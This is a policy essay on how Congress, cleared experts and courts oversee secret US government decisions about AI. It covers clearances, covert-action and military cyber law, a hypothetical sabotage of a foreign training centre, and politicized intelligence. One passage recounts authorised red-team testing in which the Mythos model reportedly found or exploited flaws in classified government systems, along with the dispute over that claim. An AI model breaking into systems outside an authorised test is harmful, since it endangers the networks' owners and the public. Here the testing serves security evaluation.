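There appears to be no public count of people with security clearances at AI companies, independent evaluators or universities. The government reported that about four million people held clearances in 2017, but not how many of them understood machine learning. Hiring figures are weak evidence at best. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in the first ten months or so of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Some of them may have brought clearances from earlier jobs, but their task is to catch spies, and they could not necessarily tell whether a classified test of an AI model was any good.

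Members of Congress need no clearance, but their aides do. Since 2021, the Senate has allowed each senator one personal aide with access to compartmented secrets, which means at most a hundred such aides, not counting committee staff. Few of them are likely to be AI specialists.

Citizenship also limits who can take part. Foreign nationals cannot normally hold a US clearance, although an agency can grant limited access to one whose skills it badly needs. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2022. Among the top group working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and some of these researchers have since become US citizens, so agencies can clear them, though relatives in China would make the background check slower and the outcome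 less certain.

In late 2026, the NSA was considering a rule requiring people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources. One source said some foreign cryptographers might be unable to read their own work once the government classified it. Companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve the research for American staff. Reuters could not establish whether the rule would be binding or who would enforce it. It also noted that governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

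The government has meanwhile offered to help companies check their staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June directive on AI and national security, required several agencies, including the NSA, to form partnerships with "willing" companies by early October. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", which covers more than clearances because, as RAND explains, the government also vets people for ordinary employment and for positions of public trust.

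A company worried about Chinese spies has good reason to accept, since it cannot search intelligence files itself. But if an agency warns that a researcher is a risk and says the evidence is secret, the company will probably move the researcher to other work, and the researcher may never learn why. A rejected applicant for a clearance can usually ask for reasons. The memorandum mentions no equivalent for a company's employees and creates no rights they could enforce in court.

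### Whether cleared experts can act as a check

One argument against relying on clearances is that they reduce the number of people who can challenge a secret judgment about an AI model. A critic needs technical skill, a clearance, a sponsor and a place on the right list, and the agency under review may control the last two. Those who meet these requirements could lose their access and income if they object publicly and, after the SentinelOne order, their colleagues could lose access too. Nobody can measure how many keep quiet as a result, but Oppenheimer lost his clearance despite having the highest access and a worldwide reputation.

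Defenders of the system reply that an outsider without access could not have done Oppenheimer's job. They can point to JASON, a group of independent scientists, mostly academics, who have advised the US government on secret technical questions since 1960. In 1995 the Pentagon wanted any treaty banning nuclear tests to allow small explosions. JASON's members studied the classified evidence and concluded that the United States did not need such tests to keep its weapons reliable. They published an unclassified summary, and within days President Bill Clinton endorsed a complete ban. Critics without clearances had argued for a complete ban for years, but they could not refute the Pentagon's technical claims because they could not examine the weapons data.

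Cleared testers have already been useful in AI. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, to test whether its models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Much of what a tester needs to know to judge the answers is Restricted Data, so the company could not have done this alone. Anthropic and the NNSA then built a filter to separate dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. However, nobody outside the government checked the work of the government experts who were testing the company's models.

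JASON's later history also shows how easily an agency can drop its advisers. In 2019 the Pentagon ended the contract through which it and other agencies had commissioned the group's studies. JASON survived because the NNSA took over as its sponsor. A panel that depended on the NSA alone would have no such alternative. The June 2026 memorandum calls for a reserve of AI experts from outside government. These experts could serve on such a panel, but the memorandum describes their role as supporting federal work and gives them no power to review it.

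An outside panel would be harder to silence if it had several sponsors, fixed terms and the right to publish an unclassified summary. But it could still only advise, as the General Advisory Committee did in 1949, when it had excellent access and Truman overruled it. The power to change a decision has to lie outside the panel, and the people best placed to use it are those whose access does not depend on the agency. Federal judges can read classified evidence without a clearance, as can members of Congress if the executive branch shows it to them.

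## Congressional oversight and the rules for covert action since 1974

Members of Congress mostly depend on the executive branch for secret information, but laws passed since 1974 have required presidents to tell some members about covert action. These laws would apply if the CIA secretly sabotaged a foreign AI laboratory, but they apply much less clearly when an intelligence agency holds back an American company's model.

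### From deniable orders to signed findings, 1974 to 1991

In the early Cold War, presidents and their aides approved covert action in ways that left little trace, so that a president could later deny having known about it. Congress tried to end this deniability in December 1974 with the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, passed after press reports about CIA efforts to undermine Chile's elected government. The amendment barred the CIA from spending money on foreign operations, other than intelligence gathering, unless the president personally found each one important to national security and reported it to the appropriate committees "in a timely fashion".

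The same month, The New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. Senator Frank Church of Idaho led the resulting Senate investigation, which documented plots to kill foreign leaders. The Church Committee also found that the NSA had kept watch lists of Americans and copied international telegrams. Telegraph companies had secretly handed over the telegrams for about thirty years, and hardly anyone in Congress had known.

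The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. A 1980 law made these the only two committees that had to be told about covert action, down from as many as eight. It also required every agency involved, not just the CIA, to report.

The Iran-Contra affair showed how easily a determined administration could avoid these rules. In 1985 officials under President Ronald Reagan began helping to sell missiles to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. They used some of the profits to arm the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, although Congress had banned further support. The CIA helped with a missile shipment in November 1985 before Reagan had signed any finding. Government lawyers then drafted one approving the shipment retroactively, and the national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed the signed copy.

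In January 1986 Reagan signed another finding for missile transfers, which directed the CIA's head, William Casey, not to tell Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), Casey reportedly signed an agreement with the Senate committee several months later, promising notice before the United States first supplied "significant military equipment" in an ongoing operation. The committees learned about the Iranian missiles only in November, after a Lebanese magazine published the story.

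In 1990, President George H. W. Bush refused to sign Congress's first attempt at a stricter law, but he signed a revised version in August 1991. That law, with later amendments, still governs covert action.

### What the covert action law requires

*Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. 3093) defines covert action as government activity to influence "political, economic, or military conditions abroad" while keeping the American role hidden. It excludes activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence, as well as traditional diplomatic, military and law enforcement activities. Stealing a copy of a foreign company's model weights would therefore usually count as intelligence gathering, but secretly altering the weights so that the model fails would be covert action, even if the hackers got in the same way.

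Agencies may not spend money on a covert action until the president has issued a finding, which is a written determination that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president may decide before writing the finding, but someone must record the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours.

Each finding must name the agencies that will fund the operation or play a significant part in it, and disclose whether the president expects outsiders to take part. Government contractors do not count as outsiders, so a finding would not have to disclose the role of an AI company that helped with sabotage under a CIA contract. A finding cannot authorise anything that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute. The covert action statute does not mention foreign law, which sabotage would almost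 always break.

A finding also cannot approve something that has already happened, apart from the brief delay allowed in emergencies. Congress adopted this rule in response to the November 1985 missile shipment. It matters for accountability because it makes the president at least consider an operation while it is still possible to refuse.

The president must then report the finding in writing to both intelligence committees, as soon as possible and before the operation starts. The committees can ask for any material an agency holds on the operation, including material on the operation's legal basis. The administration must also report failures and significant changes. For example, if a plan to slow one training run grew to risk lives or serious diplomatic damage, the president would have to consider whether the committees needed a new notice.

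In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may report a finding only to the Gang of Eight (the party leaders in both chambers and the senior Republican and Democrat on each intelligence committee), with written reasons for the restriction. Within 180 days, the president must either give all committee members access to the finding or explain why access is still limited. Since 2010, the other members have also been entitled to know that a restricted finding exists and to receive a general description of it, though the description can be so general that they have little to ask about.

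Presidents can also delay notice. The law then requires them to inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay, but sets no fixed deadline. In 1986, Justice Department lawyers read the same phrase in the earlier law as leaving the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over timing. Bush promised to report within a few days normally, but reserved a constitutional right to wait longer. The disagreement has never reached the Supreme Court.

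Congress has no veto over individual operations. Under a companion provision in the U.S. Code, an intelligence activity can begin without the committees' approval. Members who object can argue with the president in private or try to cut off the money. Just Security, a legal journal, describes two cases in which Congress used its power over funding. It banned financial support for the Contras in 1984, and it later put conditions on CIA aid to Angolan rebels, which a senior US official credited with helping peace talks. A funding ban does not always stop an operation, however. In the Iran-Contra affair, Reagan's staff found other money after he accepted the 1984 ban.

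Cutting off money also takes time. A new law must pass both chambers and usually needs the president's signature, while an agency might disable a data centre in a night. Congress can seldom prevent a single act of sabotage, though it can punish or stop a long campaign.

### The exception for military activities

Congress did not want the armed forces to need a finding whenever they hid an operation from an enemy, so the 1991 law excluded "traditional" military activities from its definition of covert action. That word was easy to apply to a raid before an invasion but much harder to apply to hacking, which had no long military tradition and which soldiers might carry out in countries where the United States was not fighting.

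Congress settled part of the question in 2018 by classifying clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities in 10 U.S.C. 394, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. The statute defines these operations in almost the same words as covert action, since in both cases the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The operation must also serve one of several purposes, such as defending American networks or carrying out a military plan that the president or the defence secretary has approved. An operation that meets these conditions requires neither a finding nor notice to the intelligence committees under section 3093.

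Instead, the defence secretary briefs the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers every quarter. Under 10 U.S.C. 395, the secretary must also report "sensitive" cyber operations to them in writing within 48 hours afterwards. An operation is sensitive if, among other things, it carries a medium or high risk of detection, political retaliation or collateral effects.

This faster reporting duty may not cover operations against AI laboratories. It applies to cyber operations against a terrorist organisation or "a country", including the country's armed forces and proxies, but most advanced AI laboratories are private companies. If American soldiers hacked one, government lawyers could argue that the operation was not against a country, and the committees might hear nothing until the next quarterly briefing. Congress could close this gap by adding a few words to the definition.

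### Disabling a foreign AI training centre by three routes

Suppose intelligence analysts tell the president that a foreign laboratory is close to training an unusually dangerous AI model, and the president decides to disable its training centre. The CIA could do this through a covert action, or the military could do it through a secret cyber operation or a publicly acknowledged bombing.

| | CIA covert action | Secret military cyber operation | Acknowledged strike |
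|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The president, in a written finding | The president or the defence secretary | The president, as commander-in-chief |
| Who in Congress learns | Both intelligence committees, or only the Gang of Eight | The defence committees | Congressional leaders formally, and everyone else from the news |
| When | Beforehand, unless the president delays notice | Within 48 hours afterwards if the operation is legally "sensitive", otherwise at the next quarterly briefing | Usually within 48 hours afterwards, with consultation beforehand where possible |
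| What the public sees | An unexplained failure, unless someone leaks or traces it | The same | The damage and the government's stated reasons |

The duty to report an acknowledged strike to Congress comes mainly from the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires a report within 48 hours after American forces enter hostilities. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations* separately requires written notice to the defence committees within 48 hours. That provision mainly concerns operations to kill or capture people, so it might not cover an attack on a building.

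On paper, the CIA route gives Congress the earliest warning, because it is the only one of the three for which the law normally requires the president to tell members in writing before the operation begins, while they can still object. A military cyber operation can be just as secret, and the defence committees may learn of it only after the training centre has failed.

Outsiders can challenge an acknowledged strike far more easily than a covert one, because the foreign government can dispute the American account and voters can blame the president. But the public still could not read the estimate that led to the attack, so people would know that the government had destroyed the centre without knowing whether the danger was real.

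The president and the president's advisers choose whether to use the intelligence agencies or the military, and an administration that wanted to avoid the intelligence committees would have a reason to prefer the military. The people involved might hardly change, since General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. An administration can also have honest reasons for choosing the military, which may have better access to the target, or the president may want soldiers rather than spies to take the risk.

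Different committees would then see different parts of the same policy. The law professor Oona Hathaway and colleagues write that the armed services committees may approve a programme to train a foreign force without knowing that the CIA already runs a nearly identical one. With AI, the intelligence committees might study an estimate of a foreign laboratory's progress while the defence committees heard about the cyber operation based on it. Neither group would easily notice that the estimate was too weak to justify the operation. Hathaway and colleagues reject a single "super committee" and would rather the existing committees shared more with each other.

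### Whether a public threat of sabotage counts as covert action

The MAIM proposal relies on a public threat of sabotage. Such a threat is meant to influence conditions abroad, but the government making it does not hide its role, so it looks like ordinary diplomacy under the 1991 law and would not require a presidential finding. A president could announce the threat before any member of Congress had seen the intelligence behind it.

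Preparing to carry out the threat is harder to classify. Hackers might need to enter a laboratory's network months in advance. The law treats their work as intelligence gathering if they are there mainly to watch. If soldiers enter the network so they can act later, their work may fall under section 394, which mentions both "preparation of the environment" and deterrence. The only visible difference between the two groups might be their commands.

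If the government then carries out the threat but refuses to confirm it, the foreign laboratory would probably guess who was responsible, and deterrence would work better if it did. Under the law, the test is whether officials intended the American role to be neither apparent nor acknowledged publicly. That test is hard to apply when they want only the victim to know who was responsible. The safer reading is that hiding responsibility for the particular attack makes it covert action, whatever the president announced earlier. Otherwise a president could avoid the need for a finding by giving a vague speech beforehand.

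Presidents sometimes discuss covert action openly. In October 2025 President Trump confirmed to reporters that he had authorised the CIA to act in Venezuela. His remark did not disclose the individual operations, and the agency still had to report them to the committees.

### How oversight works in practice

Political scientists distinguish between two ways of supervising an agency. Legislators can inspect it regularly or wait for someone it has harmed to complain. Waiting takes less effort, and it works fairly well for agencies whose decisions people can see.

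Amy Zegart's *Eyes on Spies* (2011) explains why neither outside complaints nor members' own inspections work well for overseeing intelligence. Few outsiders know enough to complain, so members have to do the inspecting themselves. But inspecting wins them few votes, because most voters care more about other subjects and members cannot boast about secret work. Term limits also forced members off the intelligence committees just as they were becoming experts. The Senate dropped its limit in 2004, but the House kept one. The appropriations committees control most of the money, so an agency that dislikes the intelligence committees' demands can look for help elsewhere in Congress. Zegart blames Congress itself for many of these weaknesses and thinks it could fix some of them.

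Unlike a sabotaged foreign laboratory, an American AI company can complain to a senator when the government asks it to delay a model. But the company may decide not to if it hopes for government contracts or fears losing access to classified work.

Zegart's account may underrate the effect members of Congress have when they do take an interest. *Tip-Toeing Through the Tulips with Congress: How Congressional Attention Constrains Covert Action*, by Nedal and Schramm, examines this effect. An official who expects hard questions may drop a weak plan before anyone writes a finding. Outsiders cannot count plans that officials never proposed, so the public record probably makes oversight look less effective than it is.

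The quality of the notices varies too. The Congressional Research Service (2019) cites observers who described some limited notices as "oral, often cursory", with only the committees' leaders and one or two senior staff present. Its *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) mentions briefings "without any written record or notetaking", which make it hard to establish years later what officials told Congress. A member at such a briefing also cannot take a paper away or ask an independent engineer whether a claim about an AI model makes sense.

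After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush's administration hid a warrantless surveillance programme from most members of the intelligence committees for more than five years, according to Third Way's *Putting Intelligence Oversight on Stronger Footing*. The Federation of American Scientists reported that Dennis Blair, then Director of National Intelligence, later told senators that neither this surveillance nor the CIA's detention programme was covert action, so neither qualified for limited notice. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, had publicly said otherwise about the CIA's programme. If an agency can leave unsettled for years whether a programme is covert action, members may not know which notice they are entitled to demand.

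More recent disputes have been about partisan briefings as well as secrecy. When American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the Trump administration told Republican leaders in advance. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, said nobody had briefed them. That October the administration briefed Republican senators, but not Democrats, on its strikes against boats it accused of carrying drugs. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Officials told Congress only afterwards, and Trump said Congress tended to leak.

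All of these were military operations, so section 3093 and its guarantee of notice to both parties did not apply. These cases suggest that if the president chose a military route for the hypothetical attack on an AI training centre, members of the opposition, who have the strongest political reason to question the evidence, could be the last to find out.

### What members of Congress said about AI in June 2026

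Warner became one of the main public sources on what intelligence agencies had learned from testing AI. FedScoop reported that on 3 June 2026, a day after the White House published Executive Order 14409, he told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that having "only a voluntary regime" would put banks and national security at risk.

Eight days later, Warner told the Senate Banking Committee what he had heard from General Rudd, that Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

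People shared the sentence online as if it described an AI model escaping into government networks. Shashank Joshi, the defence editor at The Economist, who had published it, later said people were quoting it out of context, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Rudd had been describing an authorised test in a private briefing. An unnamed official then gave Finley (2026) a weaker account in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said the model had identified some flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it had exploited them in that time.

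The difference matters a great deal for policy, because a model that breaks into nearly every classified system in hours might justify emergency restrictions. The case for restrictions is weaker if the model only finds a flaw, since defenders then have a chance to repair it and an attacker may still need days of skilled work to use it. Only people with access to the test records can tell whether Rudd exaggerated, Warner simplified what he heard, or the official played down an embarrassing result.

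Warner made his statement at a hearing where nobody was likely to correct him. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, none representing the NSA. They came from a technology trade association, two think tanks and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The public learned about an important classified test from one remark at a hearing on innovation and affordability. It might have learned nothing without Warner, but his remark was no substitute for a report that named the systems tested, at least in general terms, and explained what counted as breaking in.

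On 22 June Warner and Himes warned Bill Pulte, the acting DNI, against making large staff cuts while temporarily in charge (DiMolfetta 2026, *Lawmakers warn acting DNI against workforce shakeup*). Their warning concerned intelligence work as a whole, but staffing directly affects oversight of AI. If the people who coordinate assessments leave, members of Congress have fewer officials to question and may depend more on what the NSA's director tells them.

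PolicyRisk, a policy information site, estimates that the Senate intelligence committee has about 40 cleared professional staff and the House committee about 30. These staff oversee the whole intelligence community, so only a few of them can spend much time on AI.

### What Congress can ask about restrictions at home

The covert action law covers influence abroad, so an NSA request that an American company delay its model requires no presidential finding. Congress has to rely on the broader duty to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The U.S. Code (2015) includes covert action and financial intelligence in "intelligence activities" but does not otherwise define the term. An administration could argue that testing a commercial model is cybersecurity work and therefore needs no report.

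The committees could reasonably reply that they oversee the NSA and authorise its budget, whatever it calls a particular task. The agency also could not refuse on grounds of secrecy because, as PolicyRisk explains, the law does not let officials withhold information from the committees by claiming that sharing it would be an unauthorised disclosure. But members must know enough to ask, so a duty to report each restriction would save them from having to guess.

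Congress has created similar duties before. The intelligence authorisation act passed in 2019 required the DNI to notify the intelligence committees of foreign attempts to use deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) against American elections. In 2023 Congress ordered the Pentagon's chief AI officer to brief both the defence and the intelligence committees twice a year on a project that uses AI to analyse data for planning cyber operations. Briefing both sets of committees is the kind of sharing that Hathaway and colleagues want. In June 2025 House members from both parties proposed that the NSA write a guide to protecting advanced AI from theft. None of these measures requires the agency to report when it persuades a company to hold back a model.

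*Senate bill limits president's ability to sever intelligence sharing with Israel* (Mandt, 2026) describes a June 2026 bill that would make presidents document any decision to reduce intelligence cooperation with Israel. Congress could similarly require officials to record who restricted an AI model, for how long and on what evidence. The intelligence committees could read these records even if they were kept from the public.

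Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 (Curlee, *After Good Faith*, 2026), so they will choose the committees' chairs from January 2027. A chair can schedule hearings and press for documents, and the law requires the president to give each chair a signed copy of every finding. The change in control may lead to more questions about AI, but it will not give either committee a veto, and Trump could still refuse to sign a law restricting the NSA.

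### Secret decisions based on opaque models

Even a well-informed committee may struggle to understand a decision that officials made with the help of AI. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House national security lawyer, argues that combining government secrecy with opaque AI makes it harder for legislators, courts and government lawyers to check whether officials are acting lawfully, competently and for good reasons. National security decisions are hidden from the public, and the officials who make them may not understand the AI systems they use, because even a model's developers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer.

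In the case of the foreign training centre, an AI system might combine satellite pictures, electricity use and intercepted messages, then estimate an 80% chance that the laboratory is close to building a dangerous model. Analysts pass the estimate to the president, who signs a finding. When a committee member asks why the figure is 80% rather than 40%, the analysts can describe the data and the system's past performance. But they may be unable to say which piece of evidence decided the result, even to a member with access to all the secret information.

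Human analysts cannot always explain their judgments either, and a model has one advantage over them for oversight. A committee could ask an agency to run the model again without the intercepted messages, or to test it on past cases with known answers. These tests require staff who understand the results and an agency willing to run them. There may also be few past cases, since no laboratory has yet completed the kind of project the sabotage is meant to prevent.

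Deeks has suggested the covert action law as a model for controlling high-risk national security AI. The president would have to approve the most dangerous uses, and the administration would have to inform Congress. This would make the president responsible for those uses and give members something specific to examine. But as with covert action, a president could still delay notice or limit it to a few leaders. Unless the notice included test results and known errors, members might learn that an agency had relied on an AI system but be unable to judge whether it should have.

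## Political pressure on intelligence assessments since the Iraq war

Presidents who order secret action, and the few members of Congress who hear of it, usually rely on an intelligence estimate they cannot check. Politicization means bending such an estimate to suit a policy or a leader. Complaints about it predate the Iraq war. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned out to favour the United States. In 1976, an outside panel called Team B accused the CIA of underrating Soviet strength, but itself overstated several Soviet weapons. Most current US rules against politicization date from the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

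### What the inquiries into the Iraq estimate found

Congress, not the White House, requested the intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons in September 2002, according to Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. Vice President Dick Cheney had already said publicly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was developing nuclear ones. The agencies finished the estimate in about three weeks and largely agreed with him. American forces invaded in March 2003 and found no such weapons.

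The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that the estimate's main conclusions "either overstated or were not supported by" the intelligence behind them, as PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) recounts. But the committee found no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgments, according to excerpts published by OnTheIssues. A presidential commission agreed in March 2005, telling President George W. Bush that the agencies had reported what they believed and "were simply wrong".

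Both inquiries looked mainly for direct orders from officials telling analysts what to conclude. Officials can also distort intelligence in ways that are harder to detect.

Officials can put pressure on intelligence assessments by asking selective questions. If they request ten reports on signs that Iraq has a weapon and none on signs that it doesn't, they will get a lot of evidence for one side, even if every report is accurate. In 2004, Jessica Mathews, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, thought something like this had happened. Senior officials had demanded raw intelligence, which analysts had not yet assessed, and had set up a separate intelligence cell in the Pentagon. Policymakers are also supposed to ask hard questions, so a better test for political pressure is whether they question welcome answers as hard as unwelcome ones.

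Selective release means publishing only the parts of an assessment that help the publisher's case. In the classified Iraq estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The public version dropped many of the words that expressed doubt and did not name the agencies that disagreed. The Senate committee postponed examining how officials had used the intelligence in public, and the commission said its charter did not cover that subject, according to The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls*. In 2008 the committee reported that some official statements had gone beyond the intelligence, including claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

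Analysts may also censor themselves without being ordered to, because they can guess what their superiors want or have seen colleagues punished for raising doubts. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) found an example in the commission's own report. The CIA had removed two analysts from their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, whose story about mobile weapons laboratories was false.

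Some analysts told the Senate committee that they felt a need to emphasise one piece of evidence over another, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Committee to release critical Iraq investigation*. Democrats on the committee called this pressure, while Republicans replied that no analyst had reported being pressured (Los Angeles Times, *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*). The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) concluded that the change in the agencies' judgments during 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. Proof would be hard to find because an analyst who softens a sentence before anyone else reads it leaves no record.

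### The rules that followed

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created the post of director of national intelligence. *Objectivity*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), explains that the law required the director to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished analysis is objective and "independent of political considerations". The law also required an official to whom analysts could report bias.

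Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007 and revised in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets the detailed rules for analysis at every US intelligence agency. Under its nine standards of analytic method, analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider other explanations. They must also say whether a major judgment differs from earlier published analysis and, if so, what new information or reasoning led to the change.

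When analysts express a probability in words, they must use a fixed vocabulary:

| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates confidence from probability. For example, analysts might think it likely that a Chinese laboratory has smuggled American chips, but have low confidence in that judgment because it depends on one informant. The directive bars them from stating both in the same sentence because readers easily confuse the two.

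If two agencies disagree significantly, analysts must tell the reader. Dissenting notes existed before the Iraq war, as the State Department's objection shows, but they help only people who see and read them. Dissent also requires several agencies to have their own evidence. If only the NSA has tested a model, other agencies may not know enough to dissent.

An analyst who suspects politicization can go to the ODNI's analytic ombudsman, usually after trying their own agency's procedures. The ombudsman can open an inquiry, arbitrate and make recommendations, and normally keeps complaints confidential. But the directive gives the ombudsman no power to overturn an assessment. The ombudsman also reports to a deputy of the director and is the director's main adviser on objectivity, so the position is awkward if the pressure comes from the director.

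Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, question whether the directive can achieve its purpose. They point out that it assumes reviewers can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture what good reasoning requires, and that good reasoning produces more accurate judgments. A well-argued estimate can still be wrong, for example if every agency shares a false assumption.

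The directive also applies only to what analysts write, not to what a president says about it or which pages the White House publishes, so it offers little protection against selective release. It may not apply to the NSA director's decisions on covered frontier models either. Officials could argue that such a decision is a test result, not an analytic product, and that they therefore need not explain its uncertainty or record dissent.

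### The removals of May 2025

In March 2025 President Trump invoked an eighteenth-century wartime law to deport Venezuelans his administration accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. He claimed that the gang was invading the United States at the direction of Venezuela's government. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, disagreed. In a passage of its 7 April memo quoted by Common Dreams, the council wrote that President Nicolás Maduro's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating with" the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. Intelligence Community Directive 203 defines "probably" as a likelihood of 55–80%. The council also noted that FBI analysts thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

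The New York Times later reported that Joe Kent, then acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had asked for the document to be rewritten so that it could not be "used against" Gabbard or Trump. The request came closer to a direct order than anything the Iraq inquiries reported, but the analysts kept their main conclusion.

The memo became public in early May through a freedom of information request. About a week later, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years of experience. Gabbard's office said both opposed Trump, according to AP's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief* (2025). A spokesperson also said the dismissals were a way to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence (Defense One's *US spy chief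 fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims*, 2025).

The government was therefore accusing the analysts of the same offence that its critics attributed to Gabbard. It published no evidence that Collins and Langan-Riekhof had slanted the council's work against the president, though removing them would have been reasonable if they had. It was also unclear whether either of them had helped draft the memo. Even if they did oppose the president, that would not show that the assessment was wrong. Whatever the reason for the removals, other analysts saw the council's leaders lose their jobs days after an unwelcome assessment became public.

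Gabbard also moved the council from the CIA's premises to the ODNI's offices, according to International Business Times. The council is part of the ODNI, so the move made administrative sense, but it also brought the analysts closer to a political appointee. In August 2025 she announced a reorganisation called "ODNI 2.0", which ODNI's *ICYMI* (2025) presents as a return to the office's core work of integrating and overseeing intelligence.

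The CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the council in 2025 and has only partly resumed, according to US officials cited in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026). With fewer joint assessments, readers have fewer documents that show where agencies disagree.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Gabbard gave the Senate Intelligence Committee written testimony saying that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its uranium enrichment since American strikes the previous June (Gabbard, 2026). She left this out of her spoken statement and told senators that, before the war, Iran "was trying to recover from the severe damage" to its nuclear infrastructure (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). Both statements could be true, since a country can repair other nuclear sites without restoring enrichment, but the spoken one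 made Iran sound more threatening. When Senator Mark Warner suggested that she had omitted the parts that contradicted Trump, Gabbard replied that time was running long (Time, 2026). Warner could challenge her because the committee had the full text, but nobody outside government could make that comparison for a classified assessment.

Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and Trump made Bill Pulte acting director of national intelligence. In *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants*, O'Neill (2026), a former CIA official, saw the choice as a sign that the office was becoming more political. The following month, in *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argued that dismissals and clearance withdrawals were teaching intelligence officers to stay silent. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) discusses a survey in which CIA analysts worried about political influence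 on their objectivity. One would expect such worry before self-censorship, but it does not prove that anyone changed a judgment.

### How far behind is China?

In 2025 the agencies' annual threat assessment said that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030, according to Dawn. The next assessment, by the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), called China "the most capable competitor" and repeated the 2030 goal without a probability word. Gabbard's spoken testimony omitted the goal. The AI section of the 2026 assessment does not say how large the American lead is, though the classified version may, especially since presidents have ordered the agencies to collect more on foreign AI.

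Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that the US intelligence assessment gave AI more attention than those of the two previous years but barely mentioned its use in disinformation and election interference, which had been prominent in 2024. The administration had been closing government programmes against disinformation. The published text does not show whether analysts thought other uses of AI had become more important or avoided an unwelcome subject.

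According to the same assessment, China would probably keep seeking unification with Taiwan without a war, which appeared to soften an earlier Pentagon projection. The public version did not explain its reasoning, according to The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The classified version may explain it, but public readers cannot tell whether the change came from new evidence or from Trump's warmer tone towards China.

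The most detailed public estimate of the gap between American and Chinese AI comes from CAISI, the civilian testing body, not from an intelligence agency. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of about two months.

CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It estimates an ability score θ for each model and a difficulty score δ for each task from the results. A model's estimated chance of solving a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then compares the ability scores of Chinese and American models by release date. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

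The result depends heavily on which tests go into it. DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one university mathematics contest, but on a hacking test GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 an estimated 32%. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, including hacking. An analyst who gave hacking more weight would probably find a larger gap, and one who relied on mathematics contests might find none. Both choices are defensible because people need different things from a model.

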